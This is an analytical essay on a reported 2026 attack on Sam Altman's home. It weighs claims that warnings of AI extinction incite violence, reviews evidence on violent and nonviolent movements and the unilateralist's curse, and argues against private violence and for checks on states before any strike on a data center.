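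Organizations that campaign against the AI race condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI, which organizes protests and petitions for a halt to advanced AI development, was in a more awkward position because the suspect had used its public chat server. The group said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had posted 34 messages in about two years, held no role and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him about it.

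Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone associated with a different group, Stop AI. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* includes a statement from Stop AI that it had alerted security staff at the major AI companies. PauseAI US said its volunteers must sign a commitment to nonviolence and to obeying the law. Such pledges can't bind someone who only reads a public forum, but a group that knows its members can more easily notice when one of them is in trouble.

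### Whether warnings of extinction incite violence

Within two days the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said of such ideas that "they do have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped "a long radicalization process". NonZero Newsletter reported Lehane's and Weiss-Blatt's remarks.

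American law defines incitement narrowly. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish speech that advocates lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to cause it. A book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone, and asks for a treaty, falls far short of that standard. The critics presumably use the word more loosely, to mean that such warnings make violence more likely.

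That looser claim is plausible. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* argues that fear of the end of the world can lead people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and recalls that Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, justified nearly 20 years of bombings by saying he expected modern technology to lead to disaster. If the complaint is accurate, fear of extinction was also part of the thinking of Altman's attacker. But one case involving alleged psychosis can't show how much the warnings contributed, or whether he would have fixated on something else without them.

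People are angry about more than extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis city councilor who had backed a data center, and the councilor found a note reading "No data centers". Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reported both the shooting and the count, added that residents mostly object to electricity bills and noise. It also noted that AI executives, including Altman, have themselves warned of mass destruction.

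Yudkowsky accepts that leaders of a movement must ask their followers to behave. He also understands why societies penalize a faction that seems to gain from violence, since otherwise its leaders could send assassins and disown them. But he thinks it would be foolish to let how any disturbed person might react decide what everyone else may discuss, especially when the subject might be human survival. His argument is a convincing defense of saying that AI may kill everyone, but a weaker defense of every way of saying it.

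In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi writes that nearly everyone worried about AI rejects violence, but a few people come close to endorsing it and need to address their rhetoric. He also passes on a call for caution in how people describe particular individuals, with a comparison to the abortion debate. People can check and dispute the claim that "this technology could kill us all", whereas saying "that man is trying to murder your children" makes someone a target. The accusation is also usually false, since AI executives who take the risk seriously say they are trying to avoid it.

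### Why fear of extinction doesn't support private attacks

Yudkowsky's main argument against private violence is that it can't achieve its purpose. A halt has to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence trained in another country would be just as deadly. If the head of Google DeepMind changed his mind and tried to close the laboratory, he writes, the company would replace him. If a government ruined one company, others would buy the chips instead. No researcher has unique knowledge either, since someone else would make the same discovery a few months later.

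He contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success helps. Activists who stop one coal plant leave the atmosphere slightly cleaner. He thinks stopping 5 percent of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later, rather than save 5 percent of humanity. State force differs only because a treaty could cover every company and the whole chip supply at once.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had misjudged what an attacker might be thinking. An attacker might hope to gain time, frighten other executives, or prove that the danger is serious enough for someone to throw away his own life. Yudkowsky's point about replacement counts against the hope of gaining time, and any delay would have to be weighed against the damage to the prospects for a treaty, the only remedy he thinks could work. Governments would be less willing to negotiate a treaty that voters associated with arson, and companies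 would become more secretive. The complaint attributes the hope of proving the danger to Moreno-Gama, and whether an attack could achieve that depends on how the public reacts.

Critics found this approach chilling. When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking data centers himself, he replied that nobody reading the headline about such an attack would think AI had been stopped. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* quotes this reply and objects that he didn't say "because violence is wrong". Zvi answers that people stress the futility of violence because it is less obvious than the immorality, which almost everyone already sees.

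Both have a point. An appeal to futility may persuade a desperate person who no longer listens to moral arguments, and Yudkowsky says this is why he relies on it. But an argument that rests only on futility would fail if someone thought of an attack that might work. Attempted murder wrongs the victim whether or not it succeeds, and it endangers families and neighbors who have no part in the dispute. A public condemnation should begin with that. Yudkowsky does write that he wants Altman to live without any fear of "fire in the night". When people on Twitter asked whether he would approve of terrorism that worked, he said he would not and pointed them to a 2008 essay that gives a reason other than futility.

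### The record of violent and nonviolent movements

Yudkowsky also writes that, statistically, movements with nonviolent doctrines are more successful, especially where the police otherwise function. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference to participation, since far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, compared with about 50,000 for the average violent one. Large crowds are also more likely to include relatives and friends of the soldiers ordered to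 disperse them.

Nonviolent revolutions have continued to succeed more often than violent ones, though both now succeed less often than before. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010.

Other scholars dispute the classification. Many campaigns classified as nonviolent included riots or had an armed wing, as the struggle against apartheid did. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) studied 103 undemocratic countries and found that riots, in which people throw stones but don't take up arms, were associated with political liberalization. Selection is also a problem because the data leave out campaigns with fewer than 1,000 participants, so a peaceful movement that never grew doesn't count as a failure. People may also choose armed struggle where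 peaceful protest already looks hopeless. Chenoweth and Stephan used statistical controls to deal with selection, but these can only correct for differences that researchers can measure.

These campaigns are also a poor match for AI. Most were mass uprisings against dictators or foreign rulers, whereas opponents of superintelligence want elected governments, among others, to pass a law and sign a treaty. Studies of public opinion in democracies are a closer match. Omar Wasow (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. In Spain, Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) found that support for the anti-austerity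 movement known as 15-M fell by 12 percentage points after street violence in Barcelona. A survey was already under way, so they could compare people who answered just before the violence with those who answered just after.

Not all the results agree. Ryan Enos and colleagues (2019) found that local support for spending on public schools rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. In online experiments by Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022), reading about a radical faction made people somewhat more favorable to a moderate faction of the same movement. But the description they read clearly separated the two factions, whereas after the attack on Altman's home, prominent people in the industry did their best to conflate radicals and moderates.

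A meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest lowered it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from no effect. One of Yudkowsky's readers, who had reviewed this literature, was about 90 percent confident that peaceful protest works and 80 percent confident that violent protest doesn't, but gave only a 40 percent chance that it backfires. That seems a fair reading. Yudkowsky was more confident than the evidence warrants when he said that violent factions lose public sympathy "and then they fail."

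Another reader doubted the evidence altogether, arguing that groups that win by violence tend to rewrite the story afterwards and that few scholars would want to publish a paper praising violence. The reader cited as an example members of the Weather Underground, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, who later held university posts. A third reader pointed out that the careers of former members don't show whether the bombings advanced the group's aims. The bombings did not bring about the revolution the group wanted.

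Terrorism has a worse record than riots. Max Abrahms (2006) found that 28 groups on the US government's list of terrorist organizations had achieved only 7 percent of their 42 policy goals. However, Robert Pape, the political scientist who told The Philadelphia Inquirer that violence over AI wouldn't surprise him, had judged in 2003 that about half of completed suicide attack campaigns had won some concession. But those groups mostly wanted one government to withdraw its army from a particular territory, whereas no single government can order a worldwide halt to AI training.

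### Distrusting one's own conclusion

Yudkowsky pointed his questioners to his October 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He accepts that actions are right or wrong because of their consequences, then explains why people should still obey some prohibitions even when breaking them seems to have better consequences. Humans evolved in groups where power brought advantages. Somebody who sincerely believed that the tribe would be better off under new leadership was more persuasive than a liar, and after taking over would often find reasons to keep the best of everything. People can therefore feel entirely honest while their reasoning serves their own ambition, which Yudkowsky calls running on "corrupted hardware".

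Yudkowsky argues that because humans run on "corrupted hardware", a rule like "don't seize power, even for the good of the tribe" can produce better results for them than judging each case on its merits. He applies this to the philosopher's example in which someone must kill one innocent person to save five, and which stipulates that the killing will certainly work and that nothing else will. He replies that no human can know this, because corrupted hardware can produce the feeling of certainty. He allows that the killing might be right for a mind without this flaw, but does not give himself that permission.

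Such a rule will sometimes forbid an act that would have been for the best. Few people now think, for example, that the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 should have held back. But they were responding to murder and aggression already under way, not to a disputed forecast, and their state had abolished every lawful means of opposition. Someone who feels sure that a killing today will prevent an extinction that most experts consider unlikely has much more reason to distrust their own judgment.

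In "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a different problem, which would remain even if everyone meant well. In their example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and makes it public by mentioning it at a conference. When any member of a group can act for all, the decision falls to whoever views the act most favorably, often the person who has made the largest mistake.

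The danger grows with the size of the group. Suppose an act is harmful, and each person has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of n people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5 percent and there are 20 people, that chance is 64 percent. If a million people hear a warning about AI and each has a one-in-a-million chance of concluding that violence would help, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

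Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position act less readily than their own judgment suggests. They can talk with the others, lower their estimate of the action's value because nobody else has acted, or defer to a majority or an institution. This advice settles the question of private violence, because nearly everyone who shares the fear of AI, including those who have studied it longest, rejects such attacks. A person who comes to favor one should conclude that the error is probably their own.

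The same reasoning counts against the AI companies. If building superintelligence is a mistake and each of ten laboratories has a 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will go ahead, and everybody will face the consequences. This is a good argument for a common rule, even if the developers mean well.

### Whether governments should trust themselves

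Both problems remain when the person deciding holds public office. Leaders gain authority in emergencies, and a government that destroys a rival's data center may gain a lead in AI as well as making itself safer. Advisers who depend on a leader's favor may not point out that safety and self-interest both favor the attack. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument should therefore make a cabinet suspicious of its own case for an attack, especially when its own laboratories would benefit. Closing those laboratories first would be good evidence that its concern for safety is sincere.

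The curse applies when several states can each strike alone. Suppose five allies can do so, and each judges independently. Each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless cluster for a deadly one and a 70 percent chance of recognizing a deadly one.

| Who must agree to a strike | Chance of attacking a harmless cluster | Chance of attacking a deadly one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 23% | 99.8% |
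| Three of the five | 0.1% | 84% |
| All five | About 1 in 3 million | 17% |

Requiring a majority makes a mistaken attack about 200 times less likely but would miss roughly one deadly cluster in six. Requiring unanimity would miss most of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recognize this reverse problem, in which any member of a group can block a good decision. The veto in the Security Council is an example. Somebody who thinks a single missed cluster means extinction may still prefer to let any ally act alone, but the majority rule looks much better to anyone who also fears that attacking a harmless building could start a nuclear war.

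These figures overstate the reliability of the majority rule, because allies rarely judge independently. Governments that rely on the same informant will tend to make the same mistake, so five votes are then little more informative than one. To judge independently, each government would have to examine the raw evidence with its own experts, and preferably hear from scientists in countries with nothing to gain.

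Public justification can expose errors that secret deliberation misses. Before the invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. On 7 March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. Outside experts had found in weeks a problem that the governments arguing for war had overlooked or ignored. The invasion still began less than two weeks later, so outside reviewers need some power to delay an attack as well as comment on it.

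The review in Article XII comes only after an attack. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme would be a better model because it requires evidence to be presented beforehand and imposes penalties for being wrong. The penalties give leaders a personal reason to look for mistakes in their own case. Publishing how an agency found a hidden cluster would help the owners hide the next one, but a coalition could show the sensitive parts of its evidence to a standing panel and publish the rest.

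Defenders of early action will say that there may be no time for a panel. That is a reason to appoint its members and agree on the standard of evidence before any crisis, so that they need only days to examine a particular site. If the government that wants to attack can't persuade the panel or its own allies in those days, it should suspect that it has misread the evidence.
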